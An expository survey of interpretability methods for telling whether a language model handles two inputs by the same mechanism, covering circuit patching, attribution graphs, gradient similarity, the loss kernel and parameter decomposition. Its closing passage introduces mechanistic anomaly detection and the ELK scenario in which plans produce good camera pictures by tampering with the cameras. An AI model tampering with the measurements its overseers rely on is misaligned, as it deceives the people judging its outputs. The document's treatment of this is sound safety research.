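Relevance patching needs one backward pass, while EAP-IG needs five. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance patching with real patching on 100 pairs of indirect-object prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, its correlation with real patching was 0.956, compared with 0.006 for the single-slope method. They compared relevance patching with averaged slopes only on circuits of sparse features for subject–verb agreement in a very small model, where the two methods were about equally faithful. Their results therefore do not show which method to believe when EAP-IG and relevance patching disagree about a component.

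Li and Subramani also run the method in the opposite direction, taking the coefficients from the corrupted run. Each score then estimates how much a component's clean output would restore the right answer, rather than how much its corrupted output would spoil it.

### Attribution graphs

Both methods need a corrupted prompt. In Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) explain single outputs without one. They first train a cross-layer transcoder, which predicts the outputs of all the MLP blocks from sparse features. Each feature depends on the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted outputs at that layer and every later one.

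For a given prompt, they put the transcoder in place of the MLP blocks, fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run, and add an error term to each predicted output to make up for whatever the transcoder missed. The result gives exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt. Because so much is fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is linear:

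effect of s on t = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

These effects are the edges of an attribution graph. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph. Pruning typically removes nine out of ten nodes and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour. An open-source program, *circuit-tracer*, builds these graphs for any model that has trained transcoders.

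For the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the graph has two main paths to "basketball". One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, and the other starts from the name and promotes basketball in particular. Suppressing either group of features in the original model changed the score for "basketball" a lot but changed the other group comparatively little, as expected of parallel paths. A prompt about a tennis player might well share the path from "sport" but have its own path from the name, and a single similarity score for the two graphs would not show which path they shared.

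The error terms make circuits harder to compare. Averaged over layers, the normalised reconstruction error was 11.5% for the best transcoder of an 18-layer research model and 21.7% for the best transcoder of Claude 3.5 Haiku. An error node in a graph has no inputs and no readable meaning, so tracing backwards stops there. On one example prompt, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens and the rest to error nodes. With ordinary single-layer transcoders, 37% traced back to the tokens of the same prompt. Even if two graphs like the first one had identical features and edges, 39% of the influence in each would come from unexplained computation, which could be the same in both or completely different.

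The error is also larger for some prompts than others. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a model a request for malware written in jumbled capital letters, the model refused, and almost all the graph's nodes on the jumbled words were error nodes. Graphs are therefore least informative for unusual inputs, where a different mechanism is perhaps most likely.

A difference between two graphs may also come from the transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that was active on all twelve. They found none, and features became more specific as they made the transcoder larger. Counting shared features would therefore make the twelve completions look less alike with a larger transcoder, even though the model is the same. To get around this, they group related features by hand, but which features belong together depends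 on what matters for the prompt, and none of the automatic grouping methods they tried worked well enough.

Because attention is fixed, the graph also leaves out why the model attended to one word rather than another. For example, when a question asks what year the Second World War ended and option B is 1945, the model answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't explain how the model picked that option. The graph could look much the same for a question that the model answers with "B" because of a bias toward that letter. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later added explanations of the attention patterns to the graphs.

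### Measuring overlap

The usual measure of how much two circuits have in common is the Jaccard index, the number of shared parts divided by the number of parts that are in at least one of the circuits:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The index is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits with nothing in common. Values in between are lower than one might expect. For example, two circuits of 24 components that share 12 have 36 distinct components in total, so the index is 12/36, or one third, although each circuit shares half of its components with the other.

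Some overlap arises by chance. Suppose a model has N parts and each of two circuits keeps any given part with probability p, independently of everything else. On average p²N parts are in both circuits. The number in at least one is pN + pN − p²N, because adding the two sizes counts the shared parts twice. For large N the index is therefore about

p²N / (2pN − p²N) = p / (2 − p)

At p = 0.1 this is 0.1/1.9, or about 0.05.

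Real circuits almost always overlap more than randomly chosen sets of components, because attribution methods select some components far more often than others. In Gemma 2 2B, only 26 of the 234 components are MLP blocks, but on average they make up 23.7 of the 24 components in an EAP-IG circuit for an addition problem. Two circuits that each consist of 24 MLP blocks must share at least 22 of them, so their Jaccard index is at least 22/26, or 0.85, whatever the prompts are about.

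Circuits for unrelated tasks are a better baseline, because they show how much overlap the method and the model produce when there is no particular reason for the mechanisms to match. Hanna and colleagues compared circuits for nine tasks in GPT-2 small, such as subject-verb agreement, gender bias in pronouns, and naming a country from its capital. Every pair had a node overlap of at least about 0.25, and nearly all overlaps were statistically significant, so under a test against chance almost any two of these tasks would have counted as related. Edge overlap distinguishes related tasks from unrelated ones better. It was often between 0.05 and 0.15, but about 0.4 for close variants of one task.

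### Circuits from six tasks in five models

Li and Subramani used unrelated tasks as a baseline in a larger study. They tested five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families, on six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and the easy and hard halves of a school science test called ARC. For each task and model, they used both EAP-IG and relevance patching to extract a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. They did this once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual MLP neurons. The main results are for circuits made up of the top 10% of parts.

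The task circuit S consists of the parts that appear in at least half of the 1,000 single-example circuits. Reuse is the share of an example's circuit Cᵢ that belongs to the task circuit, averaged over the examples:

reuse = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

If the circuits were random, hardly any part would appear in half of them, and reuse would be zero.

To test whether a task circuit matters, they set its parts to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new examples. Removing any large set of parts does some damage, so they also removed a random set from outside the circuit with the same numbers of heads and MLP blocks. Necessity is how much more accuracy the model lost without the circuit than without the random set, as a fraction of its normal accuracy. The specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when they removed that task's own circuit, minus the average loss when they removed the circuit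 of each of the other five tasks.

| Measure | EAP-IG, components | RelP, components | EAP-IG, neurons | RelP, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

A reuse of 88.6% is weak evidence that a model handles all examples of a task by one mechanism, because removing another task's component circuit hurts performance about as much as removing the task's own. The difference is 0.7 percentage points under EAP-IG and 5.4 under relevance patching, and almost all of the 5.4 points come from the two Gemma models. Components that recur across addition problems mostly recur across science questions too, so we can learn little from their recurrence about how the model adds.

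Reuse can be high when the model can't do the task. Li and Subramani also measured reuse across the public training checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B. It was highest in the first 32 billion of about four trillion tokens and then declined. Accuracy on addition, ARC and the colour questions was near chance for most of the training run.

Neurons show the opposite pattern. Removing a task's own neurons hurts performance on that task far more than removing another task's neurons, but only about 4% of the neurons in a typical example's circuit belong to the task circuit. These conclusions held when removed components were set to their average values instead of zero.

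The component results call for caution because the EAP-IG circuits for addition include nearly all the MLP blocks (24 of 26 in Gemma 2 2B and all 28 in Llama-3.2-3B). Too few blocks remain outside these circuits to build a control with the same mix of MLP blocks and attention heads, so the circuits' necessity scores must partly reflect a difference between the two kinds of component. A model without nearly all of its MLP blocks also probably fails at every task. Both losses in the specificity gap would then be close to total, and the gap would be near zero even if the model had separate mechanisms inside those blocks.

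The choice of attribution method changes a component circuit more than the choice of task does. For the same model and task, the component circuits from EAP-IG and relevance patching have an average overlap of 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits of two different tasks overlap by 0.56. For circuits of equal size, these values correspond to sharing about 37% and 72% of their parts. For relevance patching, the overlap between different tasks is about 0.38. In the Gemma models, for example, EAP-IG circuits are more than 90% MLP blocks, while heads make up between 38% and 81% of the circuits from relevance patching. For neuron circuits, the task matters more than the method. The two methods' circuits overlap by 0.16 on the same task, while those of most pairs of different tasks have almost no overlap.

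The two methods also patch in opposite directions here, so the value of 0.23 does not show that one of them is wrong. But it does mean that if a circuit from one method differs from a circuit from the other, the difference cannot be attributed to the model.

### What overlap can and cannot show

Much of the overlap between component circuits comes from parts that a model seems to need for every task. In Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found 17 components in the EAP-IG circuits of all six tasks: 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, a common pattern unrelated to the task. Another directs 34% of its attention to the digits in addition problems and 47% to the names in indirect-object sentences. This can be described as a single operation, finding the words that matter, or as two operations that share a head,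 and the overlap is the same under both descriptions. Li and Subramani acknowledge that such sharing could be real reuse of general-purpose operations rather than a flaw in the circuits, and that this reuse might be part of why models generalise.

Low overlap is just as ambiguous, because the same mechanism can use different neurons or features for different content. Li and Subramani repeated the study with sparse features in Gemma 2 2B. On indirect object identification, 256 features appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits, and removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each example's own top features instead made the right name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, and that the features that select the name differ from example to example. We would expect this low overlap if the model followed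 the same procedure for every name, since a feature for "Mary" is of no use in a sentence about Frodo.

Backup components, which take over when others fail, may do almost nothing in an undisturbed run, so they get low scores and stay out of the circuit. Two inputs can then have identical circuits even though only one input has a backup, and removing the circuit changes the answer only for the input without one. Ameisen and colleagues often saw several mechanisms contribute to one output in parallel, as in the two-route network, so they consider necessity too strict a test of whether a mechanism matters.

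Finally, the circuit depends on the corrupted prompt. The two-route network, which adds h1 and h2, is an extreme example. If the input is (1, 1) and the corrupted input is (0, 1), only h1 differs between the runs, so h1 has a score of −1 and h2 a score of 0. If the corrupted input is (1, 0), the scores are reversed. The same network therefore has two circuits for the same input, each with one component, and their overlap is zero.

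The effect is less extreme in language models but has the same cause, since anything the two prompts share drops out of the difference a′ − a. Li and Subramani corrupt both the science and the colour prompts by reordering the answer options and keeping the question the same. For the science questions, components that recall the scientific fact may therefore score low, and the circuit may mostly show how the model finds the letter that goes with the answer. This may be why the circuits for the two sets of questions overlap by 0.46 to 0.86 under relevance patching.

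*Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that EAP-IG and related methods all require such an aligned counterpart. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that using zeros, averages or values from another input as replacements can also change which circuit is found for the same model and task. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested circuits found with zeros or averages against a continuous range of replacement values, and many no longer kept the model's output within the required bound. A search that checked the whole range from the start found circuits of similar size that always kept the output within the bound, but it took much more computing.

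A comparison is therefore most informative when both circuits are found with the same method and the same kind of corruption, have the same size and consist of the same type of part, and when circuits of unrelated tasks provide the baseline. An overlap well above that baseline is a good reason to look for a shared mechanism in the shared parts, but testing for one still requires an experiment that swaps activations between the two inputs or runs one circuit on the other's inputs. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found a node overlap of 0.58 between the circuit for naming a country from its capital and the circuit for naming the category of a thing, such as "gems" for diamonds. The category circuit reached a faithfulness of 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit reached only 0.2 on categories. A low overlap doesn't prove that the mechanisms differ either, because two circuits with few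 edges in common can be equally faithful to the same behaviour.

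## Comparing inputs by the weights they depend on

A circuit for one input depends on the corrupted prompt the researcher paired with it. Comparing inputs through the network's weights doesn't require a second prompt. Under this approach, two inputs share a mechanism to the extent that changing the same weights changes both outputs. If the weight changes that alter one output don't affect the other, the network is probably using different weights for the two inputs.

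### The gradient inner product

The gradient of an output lists how fast the output changes as each weight changes. Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, turn gradients into a measure of similarity by imagining one extra training step. To raise the output f on an input x by a small amount ε, the step changes the weights by

ε · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

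where ‖∇f(x)‖ is the length of the gradient. The same step changes the output on another input x′ by about

ε · (∇f(x) · ∇f(x′)) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

With its output weights written out, the two-route network is y = w1·h1 + w2·h2, where w1 and w2 are both 1. If we consider only these weights, the gradient of y is (h1, h2). A gradient step that raises y by 0.1 on the input (2, 0) increases w1 by 0.05 and leaves w2 unchanged. This raises y by only 0.05 on (1, 1) and doesn't change it on (0, 2). But a gradient step that raises y by 0.1 on (1, 1) increases both weights by 0.05, which raises y on (2, 0) by 0.1 as well.

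The inner product ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′) is a symmetric version of the measure. In this example, it is 2 between (1, 1) and each of the other inputs, and 0 between (2, 0) and (0, 2). Dividing it by the lengths of both gradients gives their cosine, which lies between −1 and 1. The cosines are 0.71, 0.71 and 0, as before, because the gradients equal the contribution vectors in this network. Like similarity by contribution, similarity by gradient is therefore not transitive.

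The result also depends on which weights one includes. Suppose y has a bias, a weight that the network adds to the sum. Every gradient then gets a third entry of 1, so (2, 0) and (0, 2) become (2, 0, 1) and (0, 2, 1). Their cosine rises from 0 to 0.2, although the two routes are as separate as before.

### What equal gradients imply

Charpiat and colleagues prove two theorems about networks with a single output. The first is that equal gradients imply equal outputs if the last layer is linear (or a standard activation function applied to a linear layer) and uses each of its weights only once. When the last layer is linear, the derivative of the output with respect to each of its weights is the activation that the weight multiplies, so equal gradients mean equal activations going into the layer, and therefore equal outputs.

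They add a corollary that if the gradients for two inputs have a cosine of 1, the gradients and outputs are equal. This requires counting biases among the weights. In the two-route network without a bias, the gradients for (1, 1) and (0.6, 0.6) have a cosine of 1, but the outputs are 2 and 1.2. Adding a bias lowers the cosine to 0.97.

The second theorem bears more directly on mechanism. If no weight in the network appears in more than one place, inputs with equal gradients also have equal useful activations. An activation is useful if changing it would change the output, so one that feeds only into a weight of zero is not useful. The idea of the proof is to divide the derivative for a weight by the derivative for the bias of the neuron it feeds. The first derivative is the activation entering the weight times the output's sensitivity to that neuron, and the second is the sensitivity alone,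 so the division gives the activation.

Transformers apply the same weights at every token position, and convolutional image networks apply them all over the image, so neither meets the second theorem's condition. The gradient for a weight in these networks is a sum over all the places where the network uses it, and the terms of that sum can differ between two inputs even when their gradients are equal.

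The converse of the first theorem is false. The inputs (2, 0) and (0, 2) both give y = 2, but their gradients are at right angles. Charpiat and colleagues reject comparing outputs because of cases like this. The gradient can therefore separate inputs that the output cannot, as a test for mechanisms must. But the theorems cover only exactly equal gradients, which two different sentences almost never have. Every practical method has to work with intermediate values, such as a cosine of 0.71, and the theorems do not establish what those values imply.

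### Clustering next-token predictions

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applies gradient similarity to a language model. It conjectures that models learn discrete pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, and that larger models perform better because they have learned more quanta. To look for quanta, the paper groups predictions whose gradients point in similar directions, treating this similarity as a proxy for using the same internal module.

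They used the smallest model in Pythia, a family of open language models. It has 19 million weights outside its embeddings. From a large text collection called the Pile, they took 10,000 tokens that the model predicted with a loss below 0.1 nats, or a probability above 90%. They left out tokens that the model could have copied from an earlier repetition in the same text. For each remaining token, they computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention and MLP weights and scaled it to length 1. They then used spectral clustering, a standard algorithm, to divide the tokens into 400 groups, with similar gradients within each group and dissimilar gradients between groups.

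Many, but not all, of the groups were coherent. In most, the model predicted the same token throughout, and Michaud and colleagues usually found a common reason for the prediction beyond the token itself. Other groups were more abstract, such as one containing continuations of numbered sequences, where the right token was a different number each time. In a small model trained on children's stories, one group consisted of the word "time" after "Once upon a", and another of nouns that the story had already mentioned.

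To test the method where the answer was known, Michaud and colleagues trained a small network on 500 subtasks. In each subtask, the network has to say whether the sum of three particular bits, out of 100, is odd or even, and a separate set of control bits indicates which subtask applies. Gradients from the same subtask were more similar on average than gradients from different ones. The clusters were less accurate, since their sizes gave a power-law exponent of about −1.1, while the true subtask frequencies had an exponent of −1.4. In the language model, the cluster sizes gave −1.24 where the theory predicted −1.08. Michaud and colleagues count this as agreement because they put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. But the method missed the known exponent by 0.3, so a result within 0.16 of the prediction doesn't provide much support for the theory.

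The experimenters chose the number of groups, 400, so the method does not show how many mechanisms the model has. It also puts each token in exactly one group, which assumes that a single quantum is responsible for each prediction. Michaud and colleagues say this assumption is probably unrealistic. When they followed individual tokens across models of increasing size, the loss on a token typically fell at several sizes rather than one, which suggests that several quanta contribute to predicting it. They also describe the method as neither very principled nor scalable.

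The theory has lasted better than the clustering. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) still derives a scaling law from the idea of quanta, but *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) objects that the quanta found after training often do not correspond to interpretable skills, and that the theory leaves out how skills build on each other. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) clusters tokens by how their loss changed during training. Clustering on the plain loss curves found only one rather simple skill, completing nouns made of several tokens. Splitting each curve into contributions from different directions in weight space revealed more skills, including some learned while the token's total loss was falling smoothly.

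### Influence functions

Statisticians had a related tool long before. An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Suppose training has ended at weights w*, where the total loss L is at a minimum, and example i now gets a small extra weight δ. The best weights shift by some amount Δ, to the point where the gradient of L + δℓᵢ is zero. Near the minimum, the gradient of L is about HΔ. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Therefore

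HΔ + δ∇ℓᵢ ≈ 0, so Δ ≈ −δ H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

and the loss on another input j changes by about

−δ · ∇ℓⱼ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Apart from the sign, this is the gradient inner product with H⁻¹ between the two gradients, which are gradients of the loss instead of the output. Charpiat and colleagues prefer gradients of the output because they do not depend on the training criterion. They add that when the training labels contain errors, the loss gradients of a trained network point partly in random directions.

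The Hessian is hard to work with in practice. For a model with 19 million weights, it has about 360 trillion entries, and it usually has no inverse because the weights can change in many ways without affecting the loss.

The Bayesian version avoids the Hessian by replacing the single best set of weights with a probability distribution over weights, in which w has a probability proportional to exp(−L(w)) times a prior. Giving example i an extra weight δ multiplies this by exp(−δℓᵢ(w)), or about 1 − δℓᵢ(w). Weights with a high loss on i become less likely, and after rescaling so that the probabilities again add up to 1, the average loss on j changes at the rate

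−(E[ℓᵢℓⱼ] − E[ℓᵢ]·E[ℓⱼ]) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, ℓⱼ)

Influence is therefore a negative covariance. If random changes to the weights tend to raise or lower the losses on two inputs together, each input strongly influences the other.

Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, describe how Kreer and colleagues adapted this to networks trained in the ordinary way. They restrict the random weights to the neighbourhood of the trained ones:

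p(w) ∝ exp(−βL(w)) · exp(−(γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first factor is larger for weights with a low loss, and the second is larger for weights close to w*. To draw samples, the experimenter continues training from w*, adding random noise and a pull back towards w* at every step. At regular intervals, the experimenter runs the network on all the inputs of interest and records their losses. The covariances are computed directly from these losses.

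### Which weights count most

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use an approximation that connects the covariance to gradients. If the distribution of weights is roughly Gaussian around w*, then

Cov(ℓ, ℓ′) ≈ ∇ℓ · (βH + γI)⁻¹ ∇ℓ′

where I is the identity matrix. A direction in weight space with curvature λ gets a weight of 1/(βλ + γ). If γ is much larger than βλ in every direction, all directions count about equally and the result is proportional to the plain gradient inner product. If γ is close to zero, the result is proportional to the classical influence function. In between, flat directions, where weight changes hardly affect the loss on the reference data, count most.

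This can change the answer considerably. Suppose the reference data for the two-route network are 99 copies of the input (1, 0), the loss is half the squared error of y, and β and γ are both 1. The curvature is then 99 along w1 and 0 along w2, so w1 gets a weight of 1/100 and w2 a weight of 1. The formula is exact for the values of y, because y is linear in w1 and w2. It gives a correlation of 0.995 between (1, 1) and (0, 2) but only 0.10 between (1, 1) and (2, 0), whereas both were 0.71 before. The input (1, 1) still uses its two routes equally, but the random changes barely alter w1, because altering it would raise the loss on the reference data, so nearly all the variation in y comes from w2.

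Lyons Keenan and colleagues want to flag outputs that the reference data do not explain, so emphasizing the weights that those data leave unconstrained suits their purpose. This emphasis is a drawback in a general measure of whether two inputs share a mechanism, because the result depends on the reference data as well as on the two inputs.

### The loss kernel

Adam and colleagues compute these covariances for all pairs in a set of inputs, whether or not the network saw them in training, and call the resulting table the loss kernel. They prove that it can reveal separate mechanisms in one case. Suppose the weights fall into two groups, and the losses on task A depend only on the first group and the losses on task B only on the second. The total loss is then the sum of one term for each group, so p(w) is a product of two distributions, one over each group. Losses from different tasks are therefore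 independent and have zero covariance. The converse does not hold, because shared weights can also give a covariance of zero if their effects cancel out.

Adam and colleagues tested the prediction on a two-layer transformer that learned addition and division modulo 97, where numbers start again from 0 after 96. The kernel for 10,000 problems, half of each kind, separated into an addition cluster and a division cluster. Covariances between the two kinds of problem were close to zero, and those within each kind were much larger. They knew which task each problem belonged to, but they acknowledge that they did not know whether the network solved the two tasks with separate weights, so the test is not quite a comparison with known mechanisms. They also gave each task its own set of tokens to encourage separation, so the weights that represent those tokens differ between the tasks by design. This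 would produce some separation even if the layers in between did the same computation for both tasks.

A third, small cluster separates the divisions of zero from the other divisions. A network can solve these problems without using the divisor. They also share the answer 0, but that is probably not what set them apart, because each of the other 96 answers is just as common among the divisions and none of them formed a cluster of its own.

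With real images, sharing a label is a serious confound. Adam and colleagues computed the kernel for 10,000 photographs and an image classifier called Inception-v1. Nearest neighbours often shared a texture, shape or colour, and the overall arrangement followed a standard hierarchy of concepts, with dogs near other mammals and animals apart from objects. But random changes to the weights of the final layer also raise or lower the loss on all images with the same label together. Because of this effect, ten sampling steps on an untrained network, which has no mechanism for recognising anything, were enough to recover the labels perfectly. Adam and colleagues therefore removed all links between images with the same label from their maps. This solves the problem for a map of concepts, but it also removes the pairs needed to test whether equal outputs come from equal mechanisms.

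Michaud and colleagues left the embedding and output weights out of their gradients, partly because these weights may reflect the input and output more than the computation in between. This reduces the confound but probably does not remove it, because the gradients for earlier layers still pass backwards through the output weights of the predicted token. The remaining confound may partly explain why most of their clusters contain a single token.

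The kernel also depends on γ. An image's neighbours tended to have the same colours when γ was low and to belong to related categories when it was high. The kernel changed little once γ was above roughly 1,000. The choice of γ could therefore determine whether the classifier appears to treat a brown dog like another dog or like a brown sofa.

In another experiment, the mechanisms probably did differ. Adam and colleagues trained the classifier with 1,000 wrongly labelled images, whose labels it could match only by memorising the images. These images formed a separate cluster in the kernel. Random changes to the weights also made their losses vary about twice as much as those of normal images, as one would expect if memorising an image takes more precisely tuned weights than recognising it.

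Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, applied similar covariances to the language model Pythia-14M. For each of 780,000 tokens in context, they measured how the loss on that token covaries with a quantity tied to each attention head, giving a list of one number per head. Clustering these lists produced 510 interpretable groups, such as exponents in formulas, sentence openings and words like "thus". Half of the groups matched a sparse feature in a somewhat larger model, and the groups remained coherent in tests on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters.

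Their theory is that the groups form because tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons in ordinary text should produce similar responses, provided the model has learned the pattern. The groups are therefore good evidence of which patterns a model responds to, but they don't show whether it responds to every member of a group by the same internal steps. The groups' match with sparse features doesn't show this either, because a sparse feature also indicates only that the model represents certain inputs alike.

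### Splitting the weights into mechanisms

All these methods give each pair of inputs a number, but they don't identify what the two inputs share. Parameter decomposition tries to do this by dividing the network's weights into parts and determining which parts each input needs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the approach. It treats all the weights as one long vector and looks for a set of vectors, called parameter components, that add up to it. Each input should need as few components as possible, and each component should be simple. A component can span multiple neurons, heads and layers.

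The original version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate how important each component is for an input. It then runs the network with only the top few components and trains them to reproduce the original output. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) keeps the three aims but replaces the gradient estimates with random ablations. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which also uses ablations designed to do as much damage as possible.

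VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of subcomponents, each of which reads one direction from the incoming activations and writes one direction to the output. A second network predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent at every token position. An importance of 0 means that one can remove the subcomponent there, wholly or partly, without changing the model's output. To check this, the method multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m, which can take any value from g to 1, and compares the output with the original. Training minimises a weighted sum of five losses:

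| Loss term | What it penalises |
|---|---|
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under randomly chosen masks |
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under masks chosen to do the most damage |
| Importance minimality | The total importance, a sum of g^p over all subcomponents and positions |
| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that matter on many inputs, slightly more than in proportion to how often they matter |
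| Delta | The difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents |

The adversarial and frequency terms are the main additions to the stochastic method. Two unrelated mechanisms can sometimes fit into one subcomponent, so the frequency term penalises frequent use, which makes the method more likely to split them.

In the two-route network, the natural components are w1 and w2. Keeping y at its original value requires only w1 for (2, 0), only w2 for (0, 2), and both for (1, 1). This describes how the inputs are related better than a similarity of 0.71 does. But if only the answer has to stay the same, either component is enough for (1, 1), and the losses don't determine which one is selected. The same can happen in a language model that has a backup for some mechanism.

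Bushnaq and colleagues report that parameter decomposition has recovered known mechanisms in toy models, including some that are spread over several neurons and some that share neurons. Earlier work also used parameter decomposition to find the attention heads that continue repeated sequences in a small transformer trained on that task. Before VPD, the most anyone had decomposed of a real language model was a single layer of GPT-2 small.

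The largest model fully decomposed so far seems to be the one in the VPD study. It has four layers and 67 million parameters, but VPD decomposes only the roughly 28 million outside the embeddings. The decomposition has about 10,000 active subcomponents, and an average token position needs 205 of them. Most of those in the attention layers span several heads. This matters for the head-level circuits in the previous section because two inputs can use the same head but different subcomponents within it. VPD also splits one pattern into several near-duplicates less often than transcoders do, so the number of parts two inputs share should depend less on the size of the decomposition.

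The decomposition is far from exact. The model's loss rises only from 2.71 to 2.72 with all subcomponents in place, but it rises to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cut-off, with only the ones that an input supposedly needs. The original model reached that level after 8 to 12% of its training. Unneeded subcomponents are supposed to be removable in any combination, but this holds only approximately. When Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging combination, the divergence from the original output was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search and 25 after 160. They argue that complete robustness to such attacks would not be desirable. They also noticed that some subcomponents seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, one when the incoming signal was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Two inputs can therefore need the same subcomponent for different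 purposes.

### Rescaled weights

Rescaling a network's weights can change how similar its gradients are on different inputs without changing its outputs. In the two-route network, we can multiply the weight going into h1 by 10 and divide w1 by 10. This makes h1 ten times as large, but the smaller w1 cancels the increase, so y is the same for every input. If we count the weights into h1 and h2 as well as w1 and w2, the cosine between the gradients for (1, 1) and (2, 0) rises from 0.71 to 0.99, and the cosine between those for (1, 1) and (0, 2) falls from 0.71 to 0.14. The cosine between those for (2, 0) and (0, 2) stays at 0 because these two inputs still have no weight in common.

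Large differences between gradient similarities can therefore result merely from how the weights are scaled. As a remedy, Charpiat and colleagues mention natural gradients, which measure a weight change by its effect on the output instead of its size. An exact inverse Hessian also compensates for rescaling at a minimum of the loss. The term γI in the Bayesian version partly undoes this correction, because it measures distance from the trained weights in the original units. Adam and colleagues hope that a future version of the loss kernel, defined for unlimited data, will not depend on the choice of units, but they have not constructed one. Parameter decomposition is less affected by rescaling because it evaluates ablations by their effect on the output, which rescaling does not change.

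### Confident predictions

A model that is nearly certain of the right token has almost no loss left, and its loss gradient is close to zero. If p is the probability of the right token and z stands for the logits, the gradient is

∇ℓ = −(1 − p) · (∇z_right − average of ∇z over the other tokens)

where the average weights the other tokens by their probabilities. At 0.1 nats the factor 1 − p is about 0.1, and at a probability of 99.9% it is 0.001. In a plain inner product, confident predictions therefore count for almost nothing, however much machinery they share.

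Michaud and colleagues scale every gradient to length 1. This removes the factor but leaves the part in brackets, which depends on the runners-up. A model might complete two sentences with "Mary" by the same procedure, with "John" as the second most likely token in one sentence and "her" in the other. The gradients would then differ because of tokens that the model did not predict. Using the gradient of the correct token's logit alone would avoid this, but it would also include the effect of anything that raises all logits equally.

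Random weight changes still give a signal when the gradient is exactly zero. If the two-route network fits its targets perfectly under squared error, the gradient of the loss is zero for every input, so the gradient approximation gives zero for every covariance. But any change to the weights raises the losses. If the changes are equally large in all directions, the correlation between two losses is the square of the cosine computed earlier. This gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so the sampled kernel still separates the two routes, though on a different scale from the gradient cosine.

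### Shared weights without shared computation

Even a perfect measure of shared sensitivity would not measure shared computation, because the same computation can depend on different weights for different inputs. For example, suppose the network with a real branch, which outputs s·x1 + (1 − s)·x2, has a weight in front of each term. The gradient for these weights is (5, 0) on the input (5, 3) and (0, 5) on (3, 5). The cosine is 0, although it is reasonable to call the network one mechanism with a switch. Similarly, if a language model carries out the same steps in layer 3 for one sentence and in layer 7 for another, the gradients may not overlap. A cosine of 0 is then useful to someone editing a stored fact, but misleading as evidence about whether the algorithm is the same.

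The reverse error occurs when inputs depend on the same general-purpose weights, like the bias that raised the cosine from 0 to 0.2. The signs of loss gradients cause another problem. Suppose the two-route network should answer "yes" to (2, 0) and "no" to (0.5, 0). Both answers depend entirely on w1, but increasing w1 lowers the loss on the first input and raises it on the second, so the cosine of the loss gradients is −1. A clustering method that treats −1 as the greatest possible difference will place the two inputs as far apart as possible, even though the network processes them with the same weights in the same way.

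Adam and colleagues describe the loss kernel as a way to find related behaviours and suggest hypotheses, because it shows correlation, not causation. Gradient clusters are best used in the same way, to choose inputs for interchange interventions. Inputs from a different cluster that produce the same output serve as the control.

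## Detecting a normal-looking output produced for an unusual reason

The methods described so far compare any two inputs, but sometimes we only need to compare a new input with a trusted set, a collection of inputs on which we assume the network works normally. If the output on the new input looks normal but came from a mechanism that the network doesn't use on the trusted set, it is a mechanistic anomaly. Mechanistic anomaly detection is the search for such outputs, and we can do it without counting or understanding the network's mechanisms.

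Whether an output counts as anomalous still depends on the level of description. Suppose the trusted set for the two-route network is (1, 0), (2, 0) and (3, 0), and the new input is (0, 2). The network answers "yes", as it does for the trusted inputs. This is an anomaly at the level of components, because the answer depends on h2, which didn't affect the answer for any trusted input. It isn't an anomaly at the level of the algorithm, because the network still added two numbers and compared the sum with 1.

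### The diamond and the cameras

The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works mainly on the theory of AI safety. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a model that predicts what a set of cameras will show. People use it to choose plans whose predicted pictures look good, but some plans would produce good pictures by tampering with the cameras.

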